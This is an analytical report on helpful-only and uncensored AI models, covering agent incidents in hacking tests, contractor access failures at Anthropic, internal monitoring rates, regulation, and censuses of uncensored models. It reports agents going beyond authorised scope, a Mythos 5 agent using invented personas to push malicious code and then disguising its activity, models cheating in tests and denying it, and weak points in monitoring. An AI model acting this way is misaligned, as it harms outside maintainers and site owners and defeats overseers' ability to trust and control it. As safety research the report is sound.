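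The experiment restored the instructions and software around the model but not its refusals. It is therefore good evidence that developers can greatly reduce this conduct without changing the weights, but it gives no estimate of how much lowering refusals contributed. Some instructions are also less effective than others. The ExploitGym agents had clear instructions to use only the intended weakness but put enormous effort into getting around them.

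### Tests on the live internet

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem with other agents. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated computer networks and retrieve protected data. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not have to escape from anything, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

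Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It used the accounts of several invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm.

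OpenAI (2026) describes two less dramatic actions by Sol. Sol used an access token that another lab's agent had left in public, and opened accounts with outside services. It also made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet, though the setup did not work.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in about 21% of its runs and Sol in about 3%, but the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts for others, which later agents found and used. The other five models had no incidents, but this is only weakly reassuring. Even if their runs were independent, 44 runs without an incident would be consistent with a true rate as high as about 7%. Less capable models may also not have got far enough to cause trouble.

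AISI blames several features of its own test for the rule-breaking. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet or that they must not deceive people, because it had thought such instructions unnecessary for models with alignment training. It relied on the models' built-in constraints, which failed in ten runs.

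The incident is therefore stronger evidence about ordinary models than about stripped ones. The institute says the configurations it tested are not commercially available. The Mythos 5 configuration may differ only modestly from real use, since Anthropic's vetted partners already use the model without the classifiers added to Fable 5.

AISI's analysis found mixed evidence on whether Mythos 5 understood that it was acting on real people. In a separate test by the security company Irregular, a model more clearly acted by mistake. Irregular told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a setup error gave them access. The invented target in one exercise had the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real one, apparently thinking it was part of the exercise. A person who made that error would be careless rather than malicious, but the damage to the website's owner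 would be the same.

Less dramatic cheating had been common. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives AISI's figures from other hacking tests, in which every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When questioned afterwards, models often failed to admit to cheating, and they called it wrong less than half the time.

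### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI's system card for Astra also describes independent tests in which the model attempted simulated supply-chain attacks and created fake identities.

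A model can complete more attacks because it is more inclined to try, better at succeeding, or both:

P(completed attack) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt).

More frequent attack activity suggests that Astra was more inclined to attempt attacks, but it doesn't show how often Astra succeeded. Outsiders face more danger from whichever model completes more attacks, and two equally inclined models can differ in how many they complete. For example, if two hypothetical models each attempted an attack in 50% of runs, and one succeeded in 60% of its attempts and the other in 20%, the first would complete attacks in 30% of runs and the second in 10%.

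In the same system card, OpenAI claims that Astra respects security boundaries and stays within its authorized scope better than Sol does. In its own tests, OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely to take destructive or unauthorized actions while browsing or doing office work. Socket reports OpenAI's figures for going beyond an authorized target as 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra.

Both sets of results could be right, because a model may stay within its limits on one kind of task and not on another. A rate of zero on one test is poor evidence of how a model will behave on a different test, especially one with less explicit rules.

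The wording of the rules may strongly affect how often a model breaks them. MindStudio, a software vendor, gives second-hand figures for another set of simulated hacking challenges, in which Astra went outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%). After researchers rewrote the rules to forbid this more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). If only the wording changed, these results suggest, like OpenAI's experiment with its production prompt, that explicit limits greatly reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

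### The missing comparison

None of these tests isolates the effect of refusals. AISI's incident report describes no matching runs with the classifiers on, and its simulations compared Astra with other models. OpenAI's experiment changed the prompt and harness. To learn whether weaker refusals make a model more likely to misbehave unasked, researchers would have to estimate

effect of refusals = R(lowered) − R(intact),

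where R is the share of runs in which the agent takes an unauthorized action. The two versions should come from the same model and have the same prompt, tools and tasks.

For this experiment, researchers could give an ordinary model and its helpful-only version the same task in a sealed simulation, with an exposed password nearby, and count how often each version used the password. They need a task that both versions will accept, such as the spreadsheet task from May, in which the agent could not reach the files it needed. ExploitGym would be a bad choice because a model with intact refusals might decline the whole exercise, and so appear well behaved only because it had done nothing.

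If the helpful-only version misbehaved more often, that would suggest that learning to decline harmful requests also restrains an agent's own plans. Similar rates would suggest causes common to both versions, such as rewards for getting results by any means. The helpful-only version might even misbehave less, if training it to comply had made it follow its instructions more closely. Khursheed and colleagues' helpful-only models gave some reason to expect misbehavior, but the evidence came mostly from what the models wrote in conversations and simple tests.

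The experiment would need about 2,300 runs of each version to detect an increase from 1% to 2% with 80% power at the usual significance level. AISI did only 122 runs across seven models, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym in a few days. A second stage could repeat the comparison with a strict system prompt, since explicit instructions might remove most of the effect of lowered refusals.

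METR has called for independent investigations of AI misconduct to establish which safeguards were active and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, according to The Decoder. But the agreed terms of the Hugging Face investigation excluded how well the safeguards worked and how the conduct originated in training, so the evidence on both comes mainly from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments.

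OpenAI also treated abuse by users and unauthorized actions by the model as separate problems when it prepared Astra for release. It lists trained refusals, classifiers and later detection as its protections against abuse.

### When refusals hinder defenders

The people investigating the attack apparently had to deal with full-strength refusals, even though the attacking agents had run with refusals reduced. Axios reports that Hugging Face ran into guardrails when it tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, so it used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, instead.

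OpenAI's July statement confirms that Hugging Face had begun containing the attack and reconstructing it with open-source models before the two companies made contact. It does not mention refusals, so that detail depends on Axios. "Guardrails" could mean either the models' trained refusals or the classifiers around them.

The case still supports the defenders' argument because it involves a real emergency. Reconstructing an attack means examining malicious code and working out what it would do, and a request for help with that can look much like a request for help with the attack itself. A refusal then delays the investigation while the intruder may still be active.

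An ordinary open-weight model with looser limits may have been enough, since nothing in these accounts suggests that Hugging Face had removed GLM 5.2's refusals. The incident therefore doesn't show that defenders need a stripped model. Hugging Face also stopped the intrusion, and nobody has published an estimate of how long the refusals delayed its response. It may have lost only the few minutes it took to switch models, or it may have lost a chance to limit the damage.

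Switching also meant using a weaker model, since AISI had found that open models lagged several months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. A defender who cannot use the strongest closed models may therefore have to use an older model against an attacker's newer one, which is a disadvantage even if the older model answers every question.

After the attack, OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme of trusted access for security work. This is more targeted than weakening refusals for everyone, but it came too late for this emergency. Developers could approve in advance the organizations that run widely used infrastructure. Smaller defenders may not know they are targets until someone attacks them, so they would still need quick approval or an open model they can run themselves.

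## Who has had access inside the companies

A company's insiders can include tens of thousands of contractors as well as its own researchers. For eleven months, Anthropic let about 50,000 people from outside vendors use its models without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. It later searched their conversations and found no clear misuse. The contractors appear to have used ordinary models that still had their trained refusals. The episode is therefore evidence of how access controls fail, but it is weak evidence of what people would do with a helpful-only model.

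### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that its blocking biological classifiers had not been running on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company first released models with these classifiers in May 2025 but did not run them on any of the platforms' traffic until April 2026. In that time, the contractors had around 133 million exchanges with the models, or about 2,700 each.

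The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the recording of anything the classifiers would have flagged, so no warning reached a reviewer and the fault could last for months without anyone noticing.

The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these workers. Many vendors could not have screened out even the least capable attackers in Anthropic's scheme, who are individuals or small groups with limited resources. Most of the workers could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with a vendor, for instance as a red-teamer.

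Anthropic had described much stricter controls. It said it manually vetted users who were exempt from the classifiers and checked their organization's legitimacy, information security and compliance with its policies. In February 2026, Anthropic listed this vetting among its protections and rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It has since raised that rating to "low" because the earlier assessment had overlooked the feedback platforms.

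The number of people matters as much as the vetting. At the invented rate used earlier, 1 attacker per 1,000 people, the expected number of attempts would be 50 from a group of 50,000 and 0.1 from 100 insiders. The usual assumption that insiders are few is true of a research team, but not of everyone who helps train a model.

The Next Web describes missing classifiers and does not mention a helpful-only model. Neither does *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the same document. The contractors' models therefore probably still refused many harmful requests, though feedback platforms exist to train models, and a model in training may not yet have all its refusals. Paid workers talked to helpful-only models in Bai and colleagues' 2022 experiments. If the same setting had exposed one of those, the contractors would have met no refusals.

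### What the search could find

To look for misuse, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, examine everything people wrote on the platforms during the eleven months. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, working on the same platforms | 757 | Not reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
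| Everything else | 62 | All |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have served either peaceful or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk.

The red-teaming transcripts are the weak point. A person who took a vendor job in order to misuse a model could have chosen red-teaming, where requests for dangerous information are part of the work. If a share q of those transcripts were concerning, the chance that 30 random ones would include none is about

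(1 − q)³⁰.

If one in ten of the 378 transcripts were concerning, the chance that a sample of 30 would include none of them is 4%. If one in twenty were, the chance is 21%. It is therefore unlikely that 38 transcripts were concerning, but the sample could fairly easily have missed 19. Anthropic could reduce this uncertainty by reading the other 348, although a reader may not be able to tell an attacker's questions from a diligent tester's.

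Misuse that Sonnet 5 did not flag is harder to estimate. If there were three harmful conversations and the model had an independent 80% chance of recognizing each, it would miss all three less than 1% of the time. The search is therefore good evidence against frequent, obvious misuse. But someone who divided a project into innocent-looking questions would fool the model in the same way every time, so its misses would not be independent. Similarly, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic wants to keep customer data from its most capable models for 30 days because some attacks become visible only across many requests.

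Anthropic also points out that most of the conversations were short, and it thinks meaningful help with a biological weapon takes weeks of sustained interaction. Thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that an attacker may be stuck on one step and need only one good answer. Who is right depends on the attacker, since a novice would need help with nearly everything, while an expert might lack one fact. Conversation length is also a poor measure of how much help someone had, because a contractor with thousands of exchanges could spread a long project over many short conversations.

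Anthropic itself draws a broader lesson from the discovery, which it says suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

### A key to Mythos Preview

The same platforms had a second failure. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. The contractors used it to reach models outside their assigned work. They had this access for several weeks, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, which was running without classifiers to block biological content.

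Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day, but the company had failed to detect the access on its own. The contractors did not reach any model's weights, customer data or the company's core networks.

Contractors at a vendor got access to Mythos Preview even though it had been withheld from general release. Thezvi reports that Anthropic checked the logs and considered the risk low. He also thinks biological misuse is unlikely, and would worry more about distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers to train another model. This doesn't require the original model's weights, and the copy could have some of the original's abilities without its safeguards.

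Here too, the published accounts mention only that the classifiers were missing. The contractors had a very capable model, probably with its trained refusals intact, and nobody has reported that they tried to cause harm with it.

### Agents without permission checks

Anthropic also reported a failure involving an employee whose use of AI it neither logged nor monitored automatically. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents, which ran without permission checks or monitoring. One of them deleted many computing jobs.

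The company calls these agents "unrestricted", which refers to their permissions on the computer and does not mean that anyone had removed their refusals. Refusals would not have prevented a deletion that nobody requested.

Anthropic discovered the agents only because of the damage. It believes the agent meant to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to check this against. Without such a record, investigators can't easily tell whether an agent was careless or concealing something. Ai.rud.is reports that new controls would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks, though monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of the sensitive clusters.

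Developers discovered several of these problems through chance or outside events. They learned of the stolen key from a tip and of the agents from the deleted jobs. Thezvi adds that Anthropic did not notice that its models had broken into real websites during tests until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. A developer that finds its failures this way has probably missed others.

### How much of the internal use anyone checks

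Most of Anthropic's internal monitoring happens after the fact. Two models examine different shares of what its staff and their agents do. Claude Opus 4.6 receives only a model's output, while Opus 4.8 also receives the prompt.

| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share examined |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | Opus 4.6 | All |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Opus 4.6 | 5% |
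| Potentially consequential actions by the most common coding agents | Opus 4.8 | 25% |
| Other programmed use with signs of tool use | Opus 4.8 | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Opus 4.8 | 0.02%, not consistently |

The chance that a monitor examines at least one of a person's n exchanges, if it samples a share f of them at random, is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

When a coding agent's consequential actions are sampled at 25%, there is a 94% chance that a monitor will review at least one of ten. At the lowest sampling rate, the chance that it will review at least one of 100 exchanges is 2%. An employee who only asked a model questions, without giving it tools, could therefore go a long time before a monitor reviewed any of the exchanges.

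Being sampled doesn't guarantee detection either. A second stage filters the alerts, and AI control researchers then read about 50 cases a week. Thezvi reports that the filter cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases also discarded most of the true alarms. Anthropic acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring, but describes them only in the unredacted version of its report. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system in February and March and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

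The monitors also check mainly for misbehavior by the model, such as sabotaging a task, deceiving the user, seriously violating the user's intentions or avoiding observation. A helpful-only model that designs a weapon for an employee who asked for one does none of these things, so a monitor could fail to flag the exchange. To catch the employee, a monitor would have to evaluate the request as well as the model's conduct.

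Anthropic plans to build something closer to this. Its goal, which it calls "eyes on everything", is to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by people and models. Thezvi thinks the company is still some way from achieving it.

### Guarding the weights against insiders

Anthropic has published more about how it protects weights than about who may talk to a helpful-only model. In October 2024, it set out plans to give employees only temporary access to weights, and to require a hardware device, a stated reason and a colleague's approval (Anthropic 2026). It also planned to use fake weights as bait for intruders. Ai.rud.is lists ten controls from the August report, including two-person approval for access to weights, hourly logins for privileged accounts and limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems.

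The last of these works because weights are large. The time needed to copy them is

time = size of the weights / permitted rate.

If a hypothetical model's weights took up one terabyte and a thief could send out only 10 megabits per second without raising an alarm, copying them would take more than nine days. The limit protects helpful-only and ordinary models equally, but it doesn't stop people from using a model without copying it, as the contractors with the stolen key did.

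In May 2025, Anthropic dropped the requirement that its security standard for its most capable models withstand sophisticated insiders. Until then, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. The August report excludes both sophisticated insiders and states that attack with previously unknown software flaws, and Anthropic says no leading developer can yet stop them. It published its caveats on the ten controls but redacted those on six.

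The security standard therefore does not guarantee protection against the insiders most able to misuse a helpful-only model. That exclusion is honest and probably realistic, but it makes the choice of who may use such a model more important. An executive planning to seize power would be even harder to stop, because the people who approve access might report to him.

### What the companies disclose

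Anthropic's Risk Reports cover models that it uses only internally, and the February edition included a separate alignment assessment of a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals. Like the system cards, these reports show that such variants exist and what Anthropic tests them for. They are less useful for judging insider risk, which depends on how many people can use a variant, who approves their access, whether they can turn off the logging and who reads the logs.

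OpenAI gave SecureBio helpful-only models to test. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed that only a few of its staff had used the prototype involved. That prototype was apparently not helpful-only, so the disclosure doesn't show how many people can use OpenAI's helpful-only models.

The companies' general safety policies base their rules for internal use on a model's abilities, regardless of whether it refuses harmful requests. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required safeguards before release for models at its "High" level, and also during development for those at its "Critical" level. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. A helpful-only model and its guarded counterpart could therefore fall under the same rule, even though the helpful-only model needs much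 tighter control.

A company that publishes its failures can look worse than one that doesn't, so the number of incidents a developer discloses is poor evidence of how many it has had. The Next Web wrote in August that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its own safeguards. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack later that month, but it covered only that incident.

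Anthropic's report is also largely a self-assessment. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request an external review since April 2026 but did not request one for this report. Instead, Anthropic had its model Mythos 5 compare a draft with internal documents and messages. In a 24-minute review, the model rated the section it checked as largely faithful, but flagged one part as too reassuring and criticized the full redaction of an informative incident. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. This is a useful check on omissions, but it is not independent, because Anthropic makes the model.

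### Reporting insider risk

Delaney and colleagues' scheme of means, motive and opportunity offers a way to organize such reports, and Anthropic's three incidents fit it well.

| Incident | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing classifiers | Models without biological classifiers, probably with trained refusals | No clear sign of bad intent, but weak vetting of about 50,000 people | Eleven months in which no flags were recorded |
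| Stolen key | Mythos Preview without biological classifiers | A few contractors willing to break the rules, for reasons not reported | About two weeks with that model |
| Deleted jobs | Agents with access to a sensitive cluster | Apparently none; probably a mistake | No permission checks and no monitoring |

The scheme makes it easier to see which protection a company relies on. With a helpful-only model, the only protections left are vetting and limits on opportunity, so a report would need to give figures for both. Without figures, "we monitor internal use" could mean that the company examines every exchange or only 1 in 5,000.

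The scheme is worse at finding a group that nobody thought to include. In February, Anthropic could have answered all three questions about its own staff and still missed the contractors. A report should therefore start with a list of every way anyone can reach a model, checked against the company's traffic.

### The law on internal use

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models and how they secure unreleased weights. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of this risk every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests, so outsiders may learn little from them.

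SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A helpful-only model that could give expert help with a biological weapon might well pose such a risk, even if it never left the company. The law does not forbid developers from keeping such a model, and it lets them decide who may use it.

Its duty to report individual incidents is narrower. Unauthorized access to weights, for example, counts only if it leads to death or injury. The missing classifiers and the stolen key probably would not have qualified, since Anthropic found no resulting harm and nobody reached the weights. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports under its own voluntary policy and says it handles SB 53's specific requirements in separate compliance documents. The public may therefore have learned of both failures only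 because the company chose to disclose them.

The European Union's AI Act applies less directly to purely internal models. Its duties for general-purpose models generally depend on a developer placing a model on the EU market, and it exempts earlier research, testing and development. The Act's accompanying voluntary code of practice calls for developers to plan for insider threats. But Anthropic's "Model 2", for example, is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and the company does not plan to release it. Such a model could remain largely outside the Act even if employees use it every day.

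## Counts of uncensored models in public, and the response to them

Nobody can count how many people run a public model on their own computers, so researchers have counted the models instead. In three censuses from 2025 and 2026, they found between 8,608 and 12,360 uncensored models and related items on Hugging Face, the main site for publishing open-weight models. Most are repackaged copies of a few thousand distinct models. The copies make a model hard to withdraw, and few of the rules in force in late 2026 apply to the people who remove models' built-in constraints.

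### Three ways of counting

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched Hugging Face for text-generating models with words such as "uncensored" in their names, tags or descriptions. By 9 September 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories (folders of a model's published files) from 1,303 accounts. The search terms also included "roleplay", so the count probably includes some storytelling models whose constraints nobody had removed. Sokhansanj tested only a small sample to see whether the models still refused requests.

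Many descriptions don't mention whether a model refuses requests, but they list the older models and data used to make it, which can help to classify it. For example, an uncensored model trained further on harmful answers is probably still uncensored. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) linked 17,104 candidate models and 1,309 training datasets in a network, labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and another 1,218 as censored, and trained a classifier to infer the rest. The classifier found 11,598 uncensored models up to 1 July 2025.

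The classifier was right about 99% of the time on the labelled models. That figure overstates its reliability, because the labels came from the models' descriptions, and a classifier is most needed for models that are badly described. Lin and colleagues also tested 84 of the models directly and judged all of them uncensored, although the models still refused about three in ten harmful requests on average.

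*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the AI security company 10a Labs (2026), covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The company searched in English, Chinese and Japanese and collected everything from 15 prolific accounts. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 results and discarded about 30% as irrelevant. Nobody checked a sample of its decisions by hand, so the error rate is unknown.

| | Sokhansanj | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
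|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to 9 September 2025 | Up to 1 July 2025 | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| Method | Keywords and exclusion rules | Keywords, then a classifier using family ties | Keywords and known accounts, then sorting by GPT-5 |
| What counts | Text models with a telltale word | Models without proper safeguards | Models whose safety behaviour someone removed, and items derived from them |
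| Total | 8,608 | 11,598 | 12,360 |
| Compressed copies | Included, not counted separately | 8,647 | 8,164 |

### Why the totals differ

Much of the difference comes from compressed copies. People often publish copies of others' models that store the weights less precisely, which makes the files small enough for an ordinary computer. Without these copies, Lin and colleagues' total falls to 2,951. 10a Labs counted 3,471 originals, along with 547 merged models (made by combining the weights of several others) and 178 harmful training datasets.

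These two smaller figures are close partly by luck. 10a Labs found about 89 new originals a month before November 2025, which implies about 1,600 by the time Lin and colleagues stopped counting. Lin and colleagues had more because they went back to 2022 and used a broader definition. Their most downloaded "uncensored" model is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that nobody had stripped of constraints. 10a Labs counted a model as an original only if someone had deliberately changed its safety behaviour, so its figure is the better estimate of how many constraint-stripped models people have published.

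Newer counts are lower because they cover only models with certain labels, so they don't show that the total has fallen since March. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with any of three common tags in July 2026. The NPR story *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News) reports more than 6,000 abliterated models alone, compared with about 600 in 2024.

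The counts suggest that the most common method has changed. Lin and colleagues identified 548 abliterated models and 1,620 uncensored through training. By 2026, according to WXXI News, abliterated models outnumbered those stripped in other ways. The change affects users because abliteration usually alters a model's character less than anti-refusal training does.

### What automation changed

Abliteration required a working knowledge of a model's internals until a free tool automated it in November 2025. The number of new originals then rose from about 89 a month over the previous 22 months to about 338 a month over the next four and a half. By these averages, about 44% of all the originals in 10a Labs' census appeared in those four and a half months. Sokhansanj had seen growth slow in 2025 and suggested that developers were releasing fewer notable models to modify.

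The tool probably explains most of the increase. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, or about 183 a month if the monthly average of 338 applies. That leaves about 155 a month not attributed to the tool, still well above the earlier average of 89. Some of these may have come from the tool, because 21% of originals carry no sign of how they were made. The earlier average also doesn't show any growth that was already under way.

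The number of accounts that had published an original model also grew, from about 640 to at least 1,055. About half of the tool's users published only one model, compared with 69% to 75% of people who used retraining.

A higher count does not by itself mean more danger, because someone who can already choose from 3,000 uncensored models gains very little from another of the same ability. In the added-harm formula, the existing models have already raised p0, the chance of success with the best alternative. Automation matters more when a developer releases a stronger open-weight model, because it shortens the wait for a version without refusals. WXXI News reports that the tool can remove refusals in a few minutes.

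That speed may not extend to the largest models. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point calls abliteration of the most advanced models uncertain and warns that it can make them perform worse. Most public uncensored models are much smaller. The most common size in Sokhansanj's census was 8.1 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home graphics card, and 41% of the entries in 10a Labs' census had between 3 and 8 billion.

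George Kurtz, whose company CrowdStrike sells protection against cyberattacks, told a conference in November 2026 that "frontier capability is available to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails", according to Stokel-Walker. That may be where the strongest open models are heading, but it doesn't describe the typical model in these censuses.

### How often the public models comply

Sokhansanj gave 50 prompts to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. 10a Labs gives 74.1% for the modified models, the figure from Sokhansanj's September 2025 preprint. The article that replaced the preprint in October reports 80.0%.

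| Version | Modified models | Unmodified models | Model that judged the answers | Judge's agreement with a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, September 2025 | 74.1% | 18.8% | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 89.0% |
| Journal article, October 2025 | 80.0% | 19.2% | GPT-5 | 99.7% |

The agreement figures are a good reason to prefer the later result, although they come from 300 answers that one person, Sokhansanj, labelled by hand for the article. The two versions describe their prompt categories differently, so the change of judge may not explain the whole difference between their results. Anyone relying on the exact figures should check the two-page notice that the journal published about the article in January 2026.

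One of the five unmodified models complied with 39% of the prompts. The other four averaged about 14%, so the usual effect of removing refusals may be slightly larger than the main comparison suggests. However, the 20 modified models were not a random sample, because Sokhansanj chose the largest recent candidate from each family first, while most uncensored models are small.

The "unsafe" prompts included requests for help with drugs, fraud or violence, as well as requests for things that Chinese rules restrict, such as a poem praising Tibetan independence. Readers who think a model should write that poem won't count doing so as a failure. But political prompts don't account for the main result, because compliance with the narrower category of harmful instructions rose from almost nothing to more than 75%.

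Lin and colleagues compared uncensored models with the models they were made from. They tested 12 uncensored models made by each method and gave each model 55 harmful requests.

| How people made the model | Requests answered | Requests answered by the models it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Training on harmful or refusal-free data | 77.6% | 20.6% |
| Abliteration | 68.0% | 12.5% |
| Merging | 65.8% | 62.5% |
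| Compression | 68.1% | 71.9% |

Merging and compression mostly pass on an existing lack of refusals, so a compressed copy is a good substitute for the original if the user wants a model that complies.

These percentages are not comparable with Sokhansanj's. Lin and colleagues counted an answer as compliance if it contained none of 227 stock refusal phrases, so nonsense could count as compliance. Sokhansanj counted nonsense, which made up 2.6% of the modified models' responses, as non-compliance.

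Neither study measured how useful the answers were. Sokhansanj found no relation between a model's size and its compliance, and some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as ones with 70 billion. But a small model that complies with a request to design a weapon still has less knowledge to draw on than a large one. The chemists and biologists in Anthropic's uplift trials used far more capable systems, so the results of those trials cannot be applied to thousands of small uncensored models.

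### Repositories and downloads are not users

One person may publish the same model in six formats, which creates six repositories without adding any users. Download counts don't show how many people use a model either, because Hugging Face doesn't publish the number of downloads per person. Someone who runs a model on rented computers may download it again each time, while a company can download it once and serve thousands of customers. Sokhansanj also had no download figures for 837 repositories.

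A rough expression for the number of people a model reaches is

people reached = D / k + S,

where D is the number of downloads, k is the average number of downloads per person, and S is the number of people who use the model through a service or a private copy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has 10,000 downloads. If automated systems make most of them and k is 50, only 200 people or companies have downloaded it. If one of those companies runs a chat service with 14,000 customers, the total is 14,200. The public figure gives D but neither k nor S.

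Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, or about 179 million in total. Five base models account for about 50 million of these. Researchers and companies have long built on those models, so those downloads are poor evidence of demand for a model that won't refuse.

In a narrower search, Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads of uncensored models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single ordinary open-weight model, had 38.4 million at the time. Interest in uncensored models is therefore substantial but small compared with the use of open models in general.

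Downloads are also concentrated in a few accounts. The article's summary attributes over 60% of downloads to the top 5% of accounts, but its results attribute that share to the top five accounts, a much smaller group. 10a Labs repeats the percentage but applies it to the number of models instead of downloads. The results are more plausible than the summary because they also attribute 85.8% of downloads to the top 20 accounts.

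Applications are better evidence of use, because someone has built something with the model. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub, though many could have only one user. New ones rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began several months before the automated tool appeared, as existing models became easier to install. Convenience may therefore have mattered more than a wider choice of models.

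### Why deleting a model doesn't remove it

The 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 for each original, come mainly from people other than the makers. Only 24% of the accounts that publish originals also repackage models, and some repackagers take requests from users. If a maker deletes an original, a copy on another account still works.

The average hides large differences. One maker's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each. The rest averaged about 1.9, and some may have had none. If an original and its c copies each disappear with probability d, independently of one another, the chance that all of them disappear is

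d^(c + 1).

If d is 50%, that chance is 50% for a model with no copies, 12.5% for one with two and about 0.1% for one with nine. Copies are not fully independent, because several may belong to one account and all may be on one site. But the formula leaves out the copies on people's own computers, which no website can delete.

Lin and colleagues found copies of 3,826 of the models they counted, about a third, on at least one of five platforms other than Hugging Face. The Chinese site ModelScope had 1,670 of them, although Sokhansanj says the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models there. Some of the 1,670 may be ordinary base models, because Lin and colleagues used a broad definition.

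Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and 10a Labs sees them as the main bottleneck in the supply. Removing all three would eliminate 4,205 copies and leave 3,959, or about 1.1 per original. This would considerably inconvenience people looking for compressed copies, but the originals would remain, and since much of the copying is automated, someone else could replace the lost copies. Removing the accounts would also harm people with no interest in uncensored models, because one of the three offers more than 26,000 models, of which 10a Labs counted only 364 as uncensored copies.

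The second-largest of these accounts, along with its 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs says that the models remain available through other copies. This is likely for popular models, but the company doesn't report how many of the 936 it found elsewhere, which would show how well deletion works in practice.

### Paid services

A person who uses an uncensored model through a website doesn't need a powerful computer or any skill in installing software. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 available through OpenRouter, a large service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Specialist services were already more common. Lin and colleagues confirmed that 52 web applications were running uncensored models:

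- 37 offered sexual role-play.
- 15 offered general uncensored chat.
- 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code.
- 8 offered sexual storytelling.

Some did more than one of these. About a third charged by subscription, about a third sold credits, and the rest were free. Most also offered ordinary models, so customers could choose an uncensored one only when they wanted it.

Their income is hard to estimate. One role-play service had more than 14,000 active users and charged at least $19.99 a month for membership. If every user had paid, it would have earned about $280,000 a month. Lin and colleagues found only 183 accounts that said they had paid since September 2023, which they treat as a lower limit. Even if all 183 had paid the lowest price in the same month, monthly income would have been less than $4,000.

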